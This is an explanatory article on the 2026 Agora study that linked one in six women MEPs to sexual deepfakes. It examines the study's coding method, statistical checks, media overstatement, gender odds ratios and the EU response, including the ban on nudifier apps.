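# The study that linked one in six women MEPs to deepfake pornography, and the dispute over what governments should do

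## The study and the terms needed to follow it

On 5 October 2026 Agora Digitale Transformation, a Berlin think tank, presented a study at the European Parliament in Strasbourg on fake sexual images of the Parliament's members. The researchers searched for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament (MEPs) on 200 websites that carry such images or similar material. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) concluded that one in six women MEPs, 46 in total, are "depicted in or associated with deepfake pornography". They also counted four men.

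Eight of these 50 members, all of them women, appeared in manipulated sexual images that were online at the time of the search. The researchers found no such images of the other 42 but counted them for other reasons, such as a page that showed a member's portrait beside a link to an "undressing" app, a forum post requesting images, or a search result for a page that no longer existed.

Some of the first news reports overstated the finding. The Spanish agency EFE, in ABC Color's *Una de cada seis eurodiputadas, afectadas por contenido pornográfico 'deepfake' en línea* (2026), wrote that all 50 had appeared in fake pornographic images. *"Sensação horrível"* (2026), from the Portuguese public broadcaster RTP, opened with the same claim but later mentioned the links to apps and the leftover search results. For most of the 50, the researchers claimed only that the women were "associated with"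 deepfake pornography.

The researchers named none of the 50. Lena Schilling, an Austrian Green MEP, chose to speak about her own case, and she gave the figures to reporters at a press conference in the Parliament that day, according to TicinoNews' *Una eurodeputata su sei viene «spogliata» online con i deepfake* (2026). She had learned in September that fake nudes of her were online. When she opened the links, she recognised the pictures. Someone had altered photographs from one of her first press conferences as a politician so that she appeared naked, she told the Guardian in an interview that Skai.gr's *Σεξουαλικά deepfakes* (2026) summarised.

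### Who made the study

Agora Digitale Transformation is a non-profit think tank that works on digital change and democracy. Stiftung Mercator, a German private foundation, funds it, according to *Mindestens 147 Abgeordnete wurden Ziel sexualisierter Deepfakes* (Rochel, 2026). Agora also campaigns, and the brief that contains the one-in-six figure includes a list of demands to the EU. This is normal for a think tank and no reason to distrust the numbers, but it is a reason to look at the count and the demands separately.

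The lead author, Benjamin Shultz, holds a data fellowship at Agora. He works mainly at the American Sunlight Project, a nonpartisan group in Washington that investigates online harms, and is writing a doctoral dissertation on how deepfake sexual abuse affects democracy. Stefan Heumann, Torben Klausa and Vivien Benert wrote the MEP study with him. Shultz had used the method before. *Who Gets Deepfaked?*, his post for the European Digital Media Observatory, describes an earlier count of members of the US Congress and a preliminary one of roughly 2,200 legislators in eight democracies. Each count involved searching a list of websites for the politicians on another list.

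Politicians are easier to study than the population at large, where nobody has a good figure for how common this abuse is. Oliver Marsh of AlgorithmWatch, a digital rights group, told the European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body, that the exact scale is hard to estimate (*Non-consensual intimate image abuse is booming in Europe*). Shultz thinks a reasonable estimate can't be made until platforms and web hosts cooperate. Studying a parliament avoids part of this problem because there is a complete public list of its members. Researchers can divide the number of people they find by the number they looked for, and can compare women with men or ministers with backbenchers. The result covers only politicians, and gives no rate for others who suffer this abuse, such as schoolgirls or office workers.

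### The terms

A sexual deepfake is a realistic sexual image, video or recording of a real person that someone has made or altered with AI without that person's consent. The press mostly calls this "deepfake pornography". Researchers and lawmakers often use a wider term, non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), which also includes real photographs, such as those a former partner shares without permission. Some legal rules cover all NCII, while others cover only artificial imagery.

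A nudifier is an app, website or AI model that turns an ordinary photograph of a person into a fake nude. The main difference from older forms of image abuse is that the abuser no longer needs a real nude image of the victim.

"Gateway site" is Agora's own term for a site whose page on a named person, with a portrait or a biography, links directly to a nudifier. *Who Gets Deepfaked?* (Shultz, 2026), the September brief that introduced the idea, described such pages as resembling a newsfeed, with biographical details and ordinary pictures. A gateway site may therefore contain no sexual image at all. Visitors can use the pictures with the nudifier and keep the results on their own devices, where neither the researchers nor a regulator will see them. A gateway page is evidence that a politician is an easy target, but a search of this kind cannot establish whether anyone has used the page.

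De-indexing means removing a page from a search engine's results. A de-indexed page can stay online, and a deleted page can stay in the results. In his September audit, Shultz searched Google for traces of one prolific deepfake site more than a month after its seizure and still found 47 records. The links led nowhere, but the listings still tied the names of real politicians to a pornographic site.

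The last term is exposure. Shultz and his co-authors sorted what they found under five codes, from a live fake image to a leftover search result, and counted a person as exposed if any one of the five applied. "One in six" is the share of women MEPs who were exposed in this sense.

### From a portrait to a search result

Making a deepfake of a politician starts with a photograph. Parliaments publish portraits of their members, and Shultz points out that a single official portrait or event photo gives a generative model enough to work with. Someone runs the picture through a nudifier, which they may have found in an app store, a social media advertisement or a gateway site. They may keep the fake to themselves or post it on a hosting site or forum, where others copy it. On some forums, users request fakes of a particular woman and others supply them; the group Open Measures documented a working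 trade in commissions on one such board, which closed in May 2026. Search engines then index the page, so a person who searches for the politician's name for innocent reasons can come across it. Each remedy under discussion acts on a different step. A ban on nudifiers acts on the tool, criminal law on the person who makes or posts the image, a removal deadline on the site or platform that hosts it, and de-indexing on the search result. Duties for app stores and payment firms act on the businesses that bring the tool to its customers and collect the money.

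### Who makes and enforces EU law

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes laws. The Parliament and the Council, where ministers of the 27 member states sit, amend them and must both agree before they pass. EU regulations apply directly in every member state. They include the AI Act, which covers artificial intelligence, and the Digital Services Act (DSA), which covers how platforms and search engines must handle illegal content. EU directives have to be written into each state's own law. Member states have until 2027 to do this for Directive (EU) 2024/1385 on violence against women. Digital Freedom Fund's *Generative AI and Gender-Based Violence in Europe* explains that the directive sets a minimum level of protection and makes it a crime to share intimate images, including deepfakes, without consent.

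According to Köver (2026), in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*, national authorities such as Germany's federal network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, will enforce the new ban on nudifiers, and the Commission's AI Office will coordinate them. Under the DSA, the Commission itself supervises the very large platforms and search engines, and it has been investigating X and its chatbot Grok since January. The Parliament can pass a ban, but it has no power to enforce either the ban or the DSA, so MEPs who wanted action this autumn wrote to the Commission and the governments.

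### The order of events

The argument over nudifiers was well advanced by the time anyone had counted MEPs. At the start of 2026 users of Grok generated sexual deepfakes in enormous numbers, some of them of children, and in January Eunews (2026) reported a debate in the Parliament with broad agreement across the main groups that the EU had to be firmer. By the end of March the Parliament had proposed adding a ban on nudifiers to the AI Act, as Henkemeier and Goodger (2026), in *The EU must mainstream gender in AI policy*, recorded. In May Heinz (2026) reported for Euronews that the Parliament and the Council had settled on the ban as part of the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the AI Act. The package became law in July and gave companies until December to adapt. The events of the autumn then followed closely on one another:

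- Mid-September: Agora's audit of the national parliaments reaches the press, with Tech Times UK's *Deepfake Porn Targets 138 EU Women Politicians* (2026) covering it on the 16th. Shultz had searched for 5,872 national parliamentarians and counted 147 as exposed, 138 of them women.
- 28 September: the Greens respond to the audit in APA-OTS's *Schilling/Reintke/Grüne zu neuer Deepfake Studie* (2026), a press release that also makes Schilling's own case public.
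- 30 September: 119 MEPs send an open letter to the Commission and the member states, asking above all that they enforce the coming ban.
- 5 October: Agora presents the MEP study. On the same day the Parliament's president, Roberta Metsola, opens the plenary session by calling on governments to enforce the ban, and speaks of 60 affected members where Agora had counted 50, as reported in The Brussels Times' *European Parliament pressures EU states to enforce ban on 'nudifier' apps* (2026).
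- 25 November: a second letter follows.
- 2 December: the ban on nudifiers begins to apply.

The letter of 30 September came five days before the one-in-six figure, while Agora's researchers were still searching for MEPs' names. APA-OTS's *Schilling/Grüne* (2026), the press release that announced the letter, cited the audit of national parliaments as the reason for it. Schilling and a co-chair of her group, the Greens, started the letter, but its signatories came from five political groups, according to Greens/EFA's *Protect women from AI nudifier apps* (2026). Rochel found German Christian Democrats, Social Democrats and Left members among them.

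The MEP study intensified a debate that was already under way. The ban was law, and a sixth of the Parliament had asked for its enforcement. On 5 October, the study gave those members a figure for their own workplace, two months before the national authorities had to start work.

### Four responses

Governments have four broad responses, most of which can be combined. The first is to ban the tools, as the EU has now done, and to fund and staff enforcement well enough to remove nudifiers from the market. The second is to punish people who make and share sexual deepfakes and to require platforms to remove the images within 48 hours, the deadline that the United States and the United Kingdom have adopted. The third, which Agora favours alongside the ban, is to make intermediaries responsible. These are the search engines, app stores, payment firms, web hosts and domain registrars without which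 the trade would struggle to reach customers. The fourth is to be cautious, because critics fear that broad rules will catch lawful speech or make developers of freely available AI models responsible for what other people do with them.

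## How the researchers reached one in six

Between 26 and 30 September 2026, Shultz and colleagues searched for all 720 sitting MEPs by name on 200 websites. Some of the sites carry sexual deepfakes, while others specialise in "celebrity leaks" or in candid pictures of women in public life, such as upskirting photographs. The researchers used Google Custom Search, which lets users build search engines that cover only chosen sites. They built ten, each covering 20 sites, and collected the results automatically through Google's programming interface. Running every name through every engine takes at least 7,200 searches.

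They then sorted each "valid" hit under one of five codes. They did not contact anyone who makes or distributes the images, and they did not download or store any. That is a sensible precaution with this material, but it leaves no archive that someone else could use to check the coding.

The MEP study has nearly the same design as the September audit of national parliaments, for which Shultz used 160 sites and eight engines. He left independent, non-attached and non-binary members out of that audit because these groups were too small for his statistical model. The MEP study covers everyone in the chamber and uses a longer list of sites, so the rates in the two studies are not strictly comparable.

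The team worked fast. The search ended on a Wednesday, and by that Friday APA-OTS's *AVISO* (2026) had carried an invitation for journalists to hear the "new findings" the following Monday. The brief shows small signs of haste. Its methods section refers to five categories but numbers them up to six, skipping three, apparently because the team adapted the text from September, when there were six. The numbering error does not affect the counts.

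### The five codes

| Code in the brief | What the researchers found | MEPs |
|---|---|---|
| C | A manipulated sexual image, online at the time of the search | 8 |
| G | A gateway site: a page on the MEP, with portrait or biography, that links to a nudifier | 22 |
| S | A findable result: a working page under the MEP's name, source pictures, or a forum request | 11 |
| S- | A dead result: Google still lists a page, but the content is not there | 37 |
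| R | A removed domain: Google still lists a page from a site known to have been shut down | 26 |

Only the first code requires a sexual image that can be viewed today. Even for that code, the researchers use the word "manipulated", which is broader than "made with AI". In the September audit, Shultz counted fewer than ten images that may have come from ordinary photo editing. He also counted one downloadable AI model of a legislator's likeness as a live depiction, although a model is a tool for making images. Some of the eight MEPs may also appear in photomontages made without AI. How an image was made probably makes little difference to the woman in it, but it matters more to an argument about AI tools, since a ban on nudifiers wouldn't cover photo-editing software.

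The researchers describe a findable result as "expressed demand", meaning that someone has put up a page under the MEP's name, supplied ordinary photographs for making fakes, or asked a forum for fakes. The code records an interest in sexual images of that person, whether or not anyone has made one.

### How far the codes overlap

The five counts add up to 104 but describe only 50 people, so many MEPs fall under more than one code. Shultz and his co-authors gave no breakdown by person, but their totals limit what it could be. The ranges that follow are calculations from those totals, not the researchers' published results.

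The three codes for something live were a fake image (8 MEPs), a gateway page (22) and a findable result (11). Together they cover 41 MEPs if none had more than one, but only 22 if everyone with a fake image or a findable result was also on a gateway page. So between 22 and 41 of the 50 MEPs had something live, and the other 9 to 28 were counted solely because of leftover search records.

The researchers found leftover records for 46 of the 50 MEPs. Of these, 37 had dead results and 26 had records from removed domains, so 17 had both types, 20 had dead results but no records from removed domains, and nine had the reverse. The other four MEPs had no leftover records.

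The brief therefore uses the number 46 both for the women the researchers counted as exposed and for the MEPs of either sex who had leftover search results. These are almost certainly different groups. They could be the same only if none of the four men had leftover results, and in the national parliaments, eight of the nine men Shultz found appeared only in leftover results.

### What a leftover record proves

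A record from a removed domain is reasonably good evidence of what the site used to host. The researchers used this code only where they could confidently establish what content had existed and who had removed it. For ten MEPs, Google still listed results from a large deepfake site that had lost its domain in June. Results from sites that New York prosecutors had seized more recently also came up for ten MEPs.

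Dead results are much weaker evidence. In the table of codes, the researchers explain that the content may have been "removed, deleted, or never existed". It may never have existed if, for example, a site misused an official's name for search optimisation. Pornographic sites can attract visitors by filling page titles and tags with names that people search for, even when the pages contain nothing about those people. Once a page has gone, an outsider cannot tell whether it used this trick or held a fake that somebody deleted. The code for dead results is also the largest of the five, with 37 MEPs.

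At most 20 people were counted because of dead results alone, since the other 17 with dead results also had a record from a removed domain. Even if all 20 were women and every one of their results was an empty advertisement, that would still leave 26 women with some kind of live page or a record from a removed domain.

Whether a search result leads to a live image or is only a leftover record also depends on the date of the search. Shortly before Shultz published the September audit, the Manhattan District Attorney's office seized eight of the domains, and he wrote that this had eliminated the exposure of 19 legislators. The October study still counts a person as exposed by a seized domain for as long as Google lists it. This rule is easier to defend if the harm under study includes what people see when they search for a name, but it also means the authorities can shut down a site without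 reducing the count.

### One in six and one in 35

About 277 of the Parliament's 720 members are women, though the number shifts slightly as seats change hands. On that count, the 46 women are 16.6 per cent of all women MEPs, or one in six, as the researchers concluded. The eight women with live fake images are 2.9 per cent, or about one in 35.

Other reasonable ways to count give figures between these two. The study breaks down only the live images by sex, so the remaining rows are ranges that allow for up to four men among the people under any other code.

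| What counts | Women MEPs | Share of women MEPs |
|---|---|---|
| A live fake image | 8 | about 1 in 35 |
| Anything live, including gateway pages and forum requests | 18 to 41 | 1 in 15 to 1 in 7 |
| A live fake image or a record from a removed domain | 22 to 34 | 1 in 13 to 1 in 8 |
| Any code, leaving out those with dead results alone | 26 to 46 | 1 in 11 to 1 in 6 |
| Any code | 46 | 1 in 6 |

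The third row comes closest to the number of women who have ever appeared in a fake on one of these sites. It may be too high, because it treats every record from a removed domain as having once led to a fake image of the MEP. The researchers could have replaced all the ranges with exact numbers, without identifying anyone, by publishing one anonymous line per person showing sex and codes.

### The test with invented names

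Such a search can return hits that have nothing to do with the politician. To check for this, Shultz ran 100 names from a name generator through the September search. Seven matched the names of real adult performers. The other 93 returned no hits, and he concluded that the hits for politicians reflect "targeted rather than indiscriminate activity".

The test is useful but small. If the true rate of false positives were about 3.2 per cent, a test of 93 invented names would still produce no matches one time in twenty, so by the usual standard the test rules out only rates above that. At 3.2 per cent, there would be close to 190 false matches among 5,872 national legislators, more than the 147 people Shultz found. There would be 23 among 720 MEPs, nearly half of the 50 found. Shultz would have needed about 600 invented names to rule out rates above half a per cent. The methods section of the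 MEP study mentions no new test, although the list of sites had grown by 40.

The men in the September audit are a better check on random error, although Shultz did not present them as one. Saliou (2026), in *Union européenne : 138 députées victimes de deepfakes pornographiques*, gives the rates as 7.3 per cent of women and 0.2 per cent of men, which implies roughly 4,000 men in the sample. If the search returned false matches for 3 per cent of all names, well over a hundred men would have appeared in the results, but only nine did. The overall rate of random error must therefore be far below the upper limit that the invented names could establish.

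Neither check accounts for pages that a site generates automatically. A gateway site could take the names, portraits and biographies of public figures from an online database and make a page for each, without anyone having chosen a particular politician. Invented people would not be in the database, so they would never get a page, even if the site made one for everyone listed. This weakens the claim that the MEPs were "targeted", especially the 22 on gateway sites.

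Some evidence counts against a wholly automatic process. Only 22 of the 720 MEPs had gateway pages, and at least 18 of the 22 were women, because the whole count includes just four men. A site that copied politicians without regard to sex would have listed eight or nine women among 22. But an operator might build a list of women only. Many nudifiers do not work on pictures of men, according to an article from the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), so the operator of a site that exists to send them customers has little reason to list men. The operator might also list only politicians above a certain level of fame, which would exclude most MEPs.

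As a different control group, researchers could search for several hundred real women who have public biographies but hold no political office, such as judges or university rectors. If these women turned up on gateway sites about as often as MEPs of similar prominence, the pages would reflect how the sites collect names rather than a special interest in politicians.

### Namesakes

The seven matches with adult performers deserve more attention than they get in the September brief. Seven in 100 is a high rate, and it happens to be about the same as the share of MEPs the researchers counted as exposed, 50 of 720. If real politicians shared names with performers as often as the invented people did, and nobody had checked the matches, namesakes alone could have produced a count this large.

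That is unlikely to be what happened. In the September audit Shultz counted 2.5 per cent of real legislators as exposed, well below the 7 per cent of invented names that had a namesake. Either he removed most of the politicians' namesakes, or politicians' names match those of performers less often than generated names do. Generated names probably tend to combine common first names and surnames, while the names of legislators from 27 countries are more varied. He also recognised the seven matches as namesakes, so he was evidently checking who the results referred to.

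It is harder to establish how he and his colleagues dealt with namesakes among the real names. In the methods sections of both studies, they refer to "valid" hits, which implies that they rejected some, but they do not explain there what made a hit valid or how many they rejected. Shultz put the full coding rules for the September audit in an appendix.

The risk differs by code. A gateway page carries a portrait or a biography, so the researchers could see whether it concerned the right person. They could also check a live image, particularly if a caption gave the politician's office. When a result was dead, the page was gone and they had only Google's listing, which shows a title, an address and perhaps a line of text. That may not be enough to distinguish an MEP from a performer with the same name. Namesakes and empty advertisements are therefore most likely among the 37 MEPs with dead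 results.

### What the search could not find

Other features of the method push the count down. The researchers searched by name rather than by face, so they would miss a fake that nobody had labelled with the politician's name. They could also miss one labelled with a nickname, a misspelling, or a Greek or Bulgarian name written in another alphabet.

The page also has to appear in Google's search results. These exclude private chats, forums that require a login and pictures on someone's own phone, as well as pages that Google has removed, perhaps at the request of the person shown. An MEP who had such pages removed from the results could be missed by the count while the images stayed online.

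Shultz and his co-authors describe the 200 sites they searched as small and often registered or hosted outside the EU. They did not search the big social networks, where the flood of images from Grok had appeared in January. Saliou mentions Emma Fourreau, a French MEP who complained publicly in July that accounts belonging to political opponents had manipulated her image with AI. The search would not have found a picture that circulated only through such accounts. It would also have missed anything on specialist sites that were not on the list. Researchers had to know about a site already to list it, and sites that avoid attention are the least likely to be included.

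These gaps and the risk of overcounting affect different parts of the result, so they don't simply cancel out. False positives are most likely among the leftover records, while most of what the search missed would be actual images. The figure of eight women is best read as the minimum number of MEPs who had a fake sexual image of themselves online in late September, and the real number could be a good deal higher. The figure of 50 could be too high or too low.

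### How the news reports changed the finding

EFE's report that all 50 MEPs had appeared in fake pornographic images seems to have spread through the news agencies. Executive Digest's *Cerca de 50 eurodeputados aparecem em pornografia 'deepfake* (2026), which carried copy from the Portuguese agency Lusa, opened with almost the same sentence in Portuguese, reporting that 46 women and four men "appeared" in images made without their consent. In Latvia, nra.lv's *Mūs izģērba bez mūsu piekrišanas* (2026) introduced Schilling as one of 50 MEPs who had become victims of sexual deepfakes.

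Journalists had covered the September audit in a similar way. Saliou's headline called the 138 women in national parliaments "victims" of pornographic deepfakes, though her article explained that the count included people whom the sites had merely associated with such images. Rochel described all 147 legislators as targets but made clear that the researchers had found fake images or videos in only 38 cases, about a quarter of the total. Among MEPs the proportion was lower, at eight of 50, or 16 per cent.

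Some reporters were more careful. Despite its lurid headline, Tech Times UK's *EU Women Politicians Targeted by Sick AI 'Nudifier' Apps* (2026) noted that exposure does not necessarily mean an explicit deepfake of each politician was online. It also mentioned that some cases rested on websites or search results connected to nudifiers.

The researchers bear some responsibility for the confusion. The phrase "depicted in or associated with" is accurate, but it combines a serious and specific harm with a much looser one that accounts for most of the cases. The study's subtitle is "Sexualised Deepfakes of Women MEPs", and the results section is headed "50 MEPs affected by deepfake pornography". A reporter on a deadline could easily get the wrong idea, although the correct figure of eight is in a table on the same page.

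Metsola's figure of 60 is higher than Agora's. Her claim in the speech was also stronger, since she spoke of sites that publish false and altered images, according to The Brussels Times. Italian Network's *DONNE E DEEPFAKE* (2026) similarly reported that she spoke of 60 members, mainly women, and of sites that had published false sexualised images of them. The summary at the top of Observador's *Roberta Metsola promete resposta a caso de eurodeputados vítimas de deepfakes* (2026) refers instead to 60 women.

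None of these reports gives a source for the 60. A Slovenian report on Siol.net, *Več evropskih poslank tarča poronografskih spletnih strani*, gives the figure as "approximately 60", so it may have been rounded or provisional. The Parliament's administration may also have known of cases that members had reported privately, which a search of public websites would miss. Both explanations are guesses. Agora published its method and a breakdown for its figure of 50, so that is the better figure to cite until someone explains the 60 in similar detail.

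### Why the researchers count association as harm

One reason Shultz and his colleagues didn't stop at the eight was that a search listing can damage a person's reputation and mental health even after the deepfake has gone offline, according to Rochel's account of their argument. A voter or employer who looks up the name sees it beside the name of a pornographic site and may not click through to learn that the page is empty. The argument that such listings do harm is plausible, and it applies even when the content never existed, because the person reading the listing can't tell the difference. Whether search engines should have to delete the listings is a separate question.

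Gateway sites also matter, because a count of published images would miss every fake that a visitor makes there and keeps private. But the researchers observed an opportunity for abuse, and the number of people who took it could be zero for some of the 22 MEPs and large for others.

There is also a practical reason to count removed content. A count of only live images would include someone whose fake nude went up in September but not someone whose fake came down in August after two years online, even though the second person has suffered at least as much.

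These are good reasons to measure association, but being associated with these sites is not the same as appearing in a fake. A woman whose official portrait sits beside a link to a nudifier has a legitimate complaint, but it differs from that of Schilling, who opened a link and saw herself naked. If the researchers screened out namesakes, the data show that one in six women MEPs had some traceable link to sites that make, host or advertise sexual deepfakes, but not that one in six has appeared in deepfake pornography. Even if every record from a removed domain represented a real fake, at most about one in eight would ever have appeared on these sites.

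The study's title and many of the news reports use the word "targeted". It fits cases where someone altered a politician's photograph or asked a forum to do it, because that person singled her out. It fits less well where a site may have copied her biography from a database or put her name in a page title to attract visitors. A more accurate headline would have said that researchers found fake sexual images of eight women MEPs online and linked 38 other women to the trade in such images.

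## How exposure differs between women and men

The eight MEPs with live fake images were all women, as were 46 of the 50 whom the researchers counted as exposed. Four men are too few to analyse in detail, so most of Shultz's published findings on the difference between the sexes come from his larger September audit of national parliaments.

### The audit of national parliaments

For that audit, Shultz searched 160 websites between 16 and 20 July 2026, looking for 5,872 members of parliament from all 27 EU states. He left out upper houses and covered 94.4 per cent of the about 6,218 sitting members of the remaining chambers. Only 36 of the sites returned hits.

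The study counted 138 women, from 22 countries, and nine men as exposed. It found fake images or videos directly in 38 cases. Eight of the nine men appeared only in leftover search results, so Tech Times UK was wrong to place everyone outside those 38 cases on gateway pages. At most one of roughly 4,000 men therefore had anything live under his name. Several of the gateway pages rated women's bodies and linked to their social media accounts.

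### What "33 times" means

Shultz's best-known result is that women are 33 times more likely than men to be exposed. The 33 is an odds ratio, which here means the odds of exposure for women divided by the odds for men. Each group's odds are the number of people exposed divided by the number not exposed.

Shultz's brief gives the number of exposed women and men but not the number searched for. The percentages that Saliou reported imply about 1,890 women and 3,980 men, and the calculation then runs as follows:

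- Women: 138 exposed and about 1,752 not, so the odds are 0.079.
- Men: 9 exposed and about 3,973 not, so the odds are 0.0023.
- Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of about 35.

About 7.3 per cent of the women and 0.23 per cent of the men were exposed, so the women's share was 32 times the men's. The figure in "33 times more likely" is a ratio of odds, though most people will read it as a ratio of shares. The difference is small here because exposure was rare in both groups.

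The small number of exposed men matters more. The odds ratio would have been 26 with 12 exposed men instead of nine, and 52 with six. A standard 95 per cent confidence interval calculated from the same counts runs from about 18 to 68. The gap is certainly very large, but the estimate of its size is imprecise.

### What the regression adjusted for

The 35 is a raw figure. Women in parliament might differ from men in other ways that affect exposure. If they were younger on average, for instance, and younger politicians attracted more of this abuse, some of the gap would be due to age. Shultz used a logistic regression to compare women with men who were similar in other respects. In simplified form, the model is:

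log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b₁ × woman + b₂ × age + b₃ × senior office + …

Here p is the probability that a member is exposed, and "woman" is 1 for women and 0 for men. The adjusted odds ratio, which is the constant e raised to the power b₁, was 33. Besides sex, age and senior office, the model included political orientation, whether the member's country had a law specifically on deepfakes, and whether the member's name suggested a migration background. To judge migration background, Shultz used Nationalize.io, a service that guesses nationality from names, and he acknowledged that doing so is difficult across so many countries.

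Ordinary logistic regression tends to exaggerate effects when very few people in a group have experienced the event, and it gives no finite estimate if none have. Shultz therefore applied a Firth correction, which adds a penalty that moderates extreme estimates. When sex is the only characteristic in the model, the correction amounts to adding half a person to each of four groups: exposed women, other women, exposed men and other men. For the national counts, this lowers the odds ratio from 35 to 33.

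That figure already matches the published result without any adjustment for age, rank or other characteristics. Those characteristics evidently had little effect on the estimate, or their effects cancelled out, so differences in age or seniority between the women and men in these parliaments do not explain the gap.

### The same calculation for MEPs

About 277 MEPs are women and 443 are men. With 46 women and four men exposed, the odds of exposure are 0.199 for women and 0.0091 for men, an odds ratio of about 22. A plainer comparison uses the share of each group exposed, by which women MEPs were about 18 times as likely to be exposed as men. This ratio is lower than the odds ratio because exposure, in the researchers' broad sense, is no longer rare among the women.

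The "33 times" figure that often accompanies the MEP figure comes from the national audit, not the study of MEPs. Shultz and colleagues attribute it correctly. The distinction is easily lost in a short article, and *La pornografía 'deepfake' contra las mujeres políticas se extiende por Europa* (Martínez Collado, 2026), a piece about MEPs, uses the 33 in its summary.

A ratio of 22 is weak evidence that the gap is smaller in the European Parliament. With only four men in the count, the confidence interval runs from about 8 to 61. Random errors also lower the ratio, because a false match is about as likely to involve a man as a woman. If some of the four men were counted because of an empty page or a namesake, the true ratio is higher than 22. For live fake images, the count is eight women and no men, so the ordinary odds ratio requires dividing by zero. Adding 0.5 to each count gives a ratio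 of 28, but eight cases are too few for a precise estimate.

### Seniority

Among women in national parliaments, Shultz found substantially higher predicted exposure for current and former cabinet members and party leaders. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference (p < 0.001). He regards the pattern as structural, because politicians reach these positions mainly through political success, and he describes exposure as a harm that comes with greater public standing for women.

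It is much harder to establish whether senior men face a similar increase in exposure, because the data include only nine exposed men. In a logistic model, the gap between women and men can also widen with rank even when rank multiplies the odds by the same factor for both sexes. If senior office tripled everyone's odds (an invented figure), a woman's 6 per cent chance of exposure would rise to 16 per cent, and a man's 0.2 per cent chance to 0.6 per cent. The gap would grow from about 6 percentage points to more than 15, although the odds ratio between the sexes would stay the same.

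In Shultz's earlier, preliminary study of eight democracies, gender was also by far the strongest predictor, but seniority, age and migration background "predicted little", which is a reason for caution. The published summaries do not explain the difference. The larger audit may have had enough cases to detect an effect that the smaller one missed.

The choice of sites is another possible explanation. The preliminary study used about two dozen sites that host deepfakes, while the July search covered 160 and also counted gateway pages. If the operators of gateway pages choose names by fame, counting those pages would produce a link with seniority even if people made no more fakes of ministers than of backbenchers. Shultz could check this by repeating the analysis on the 38 live cases alone, although that is a small sample for a model with this many variables.

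### Political groups

The exposed MEPs belong to at least seven of the Parliament's eight political groups, from The Left to the far-right Europe of Sovereign Nations. Shultz and colleagues conclude that the problem affects all the major groups. Their list omits the European Conservatives and Reformists, one of the larger groups, without explanation. They may have forgotten it, or the search may have found none of its members.

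The study does not report the number of exposed members in each political group. With 50 people spread across the chamber, most groups would appear on the list even if some had a much higher rate than others. The list does show that the problem affects more than one side of politics, which probably helps explain why MEPs from rival groups have been able to work together on it.

### Gender or visibility

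Visibility cannot explain the gap between women and men. Almost none of the roughly 4,000 men in the national audit were exposed, though they included ministers and party leaders, some of them among the best-known people in their countries. Visibility may, however, explain why some women are exposed and others are not.

The model is poorly suited to testing this because senior office is only a rough measure of fame. It counts a backbencher with a huge social media following as junior and a former minister whom few voters remember as senior. The sample also misses many serving ministers in countries such as France and the Netherlands, where ministers have to give up their seats in parliament. News coverage, search traffic or the number of photographs online would measure fame better, and would let researchers compare equally famous women who hold different offices.

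The gap between women and men seems to be about as large outside politics. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) examined in detail more than 2,000 downloadable AI models that each reproduce a particular person's likeness, and found that 96 per cent were of women. If women make up about half of the people whom users might choose, a woman is 24 times as likely as a man to be the subject, which is close to the ratio for MEPs. The comparison is crude, because nobody knows the real pool from which users choose. But the subjects ranged from celebrities to Instagram users without many followers, so fame was not a requirement.

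The tools also contribute to the gap. *A Weapon Against Women in Politics* (Stephan, 2025), a report for the US think tank New America, cites a study in which 19 of 20 nudifier apps explicitly specialised in undressing women. Abusers would therefore have far fewer apps to choose from for making fake nudes of men.

Shultz and colleagues write that the aim of making fakes of politicians is to "humiliate, silence and push them out of public roles". Stephan cites research suggesting that most perpetrators have other motives, such as voyeurism, profit and social status. An odds ratio can't show which view is right, because someone who collects fake nudes of famous women and someone who wants to drive a minister out of office may create exactly the same page.

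### One in 14 and one in six

About one in 14 women in national parliaments was exposed, compared with one in six women MEPs. The two searches differ too much to show that MEPs are more than twice as likely to suffer this abuse. The list of sites, the codes and the members covered all changed, and the researchers searched for MEPs ten weeks later, after prosecutors in New York had seized several of the sites.

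Comparing only live fake images removes some of these differences and most of the gap. In the national audit, the 38 live cases amount to about 2 per cent of the women, assuming at least 37 of the 38 were women. Among women MEPs the figure is 2.9 per cent, or eight of 277. The national rate would predict five or six cases in a group that size, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

The large difference is in everything else the researchers counted, such as gateway pages, forum requests and leftover records. About 5 per cent of women in national parliaments were exposed only in these ways, compared with nearly 14 per cent of women MEPs. The rate for men was also higher in the European Parliament, at about one in 111 compared with one in 440. With so few men this could be chance, but it is what one would expect if the second search had been broader. To find out whether MEPs are at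 greater risk, the researchers would need to search for both groups on the same sites in the same week.

### The study of the US Congress

All this work was modeled on a study of members of the US Congress, published in December 2024 by the American Sunlight Project, where Shultz works. Its researchers searched 11 well-known deepfake sites for every member and recorded how often each name came up. According to USA Today's *Women lawmakers 70 times more likely to be victims of deepfake porn* (2024), they included nicknames and abbreviations, and put names in quotation marks to reduce unrelated matches.

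The American Sunlight Project found 35,239 mentions of 26 members of Congress, 25 of them women. *Deepfake Pornography Targeting Members of Congress*, the group's announcement of the results, reported that nearly one in six women and one in 386 men were depicted, and that women were 70 times more likely to be. The ratio of the two shares is closer to 60, so the 70 looks like another odds ratio. It also depends on a single man, and would have fallen by about half if the researchers had found two.

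| | US Congress | National parliaments | European Parliament |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time of search | Early November 2024 | 16–20 July 2026 | 26–30 September 2026 |
| Sites searched | 11 | 160 | 200 |
| Women counted | 25 (nearly 1 in 6) | 138 (1 in 14) | 46 (1 in 6) |
| Men counted | 1 (1 in 386) | 9 (about 1 in 440) | 4 (about 1 in 111) |
| Women compared with men | 70 times | 33 times (adjusted odds ratio) | 22 times (unadjusted odds ratio) |

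Older members of Congress were slightly less likely to appear, and the researchers found no link with party or state. The announcement therefore described the attacks as "indiscriminate except for their focus on gender". That is a strong conclusion, since with only 26 people, only a very large difference between the parties would have shown up.

The researchers acknowledged other limits. Their data covered only a few days, they did not record the context of each mention, and common names could have inflated the count. A mention is not the same as an image, though the announcement treats the 35,000 mentions as pieces of content depicting members.

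When the researchers warned the affected members of Congress, content about 14 of them disappeared within 48 hours. At least nine still had traces on the sites' landing or search pages, or in Google. The researchers could not explain the removals, according to The Markup's *1 in 6 Congresswomen Targeted by AI-Generated Sexually Explicit Deepfakes* (2024), but they said women without the resources of a member of Congress would be very unlikely to get such a quick response.

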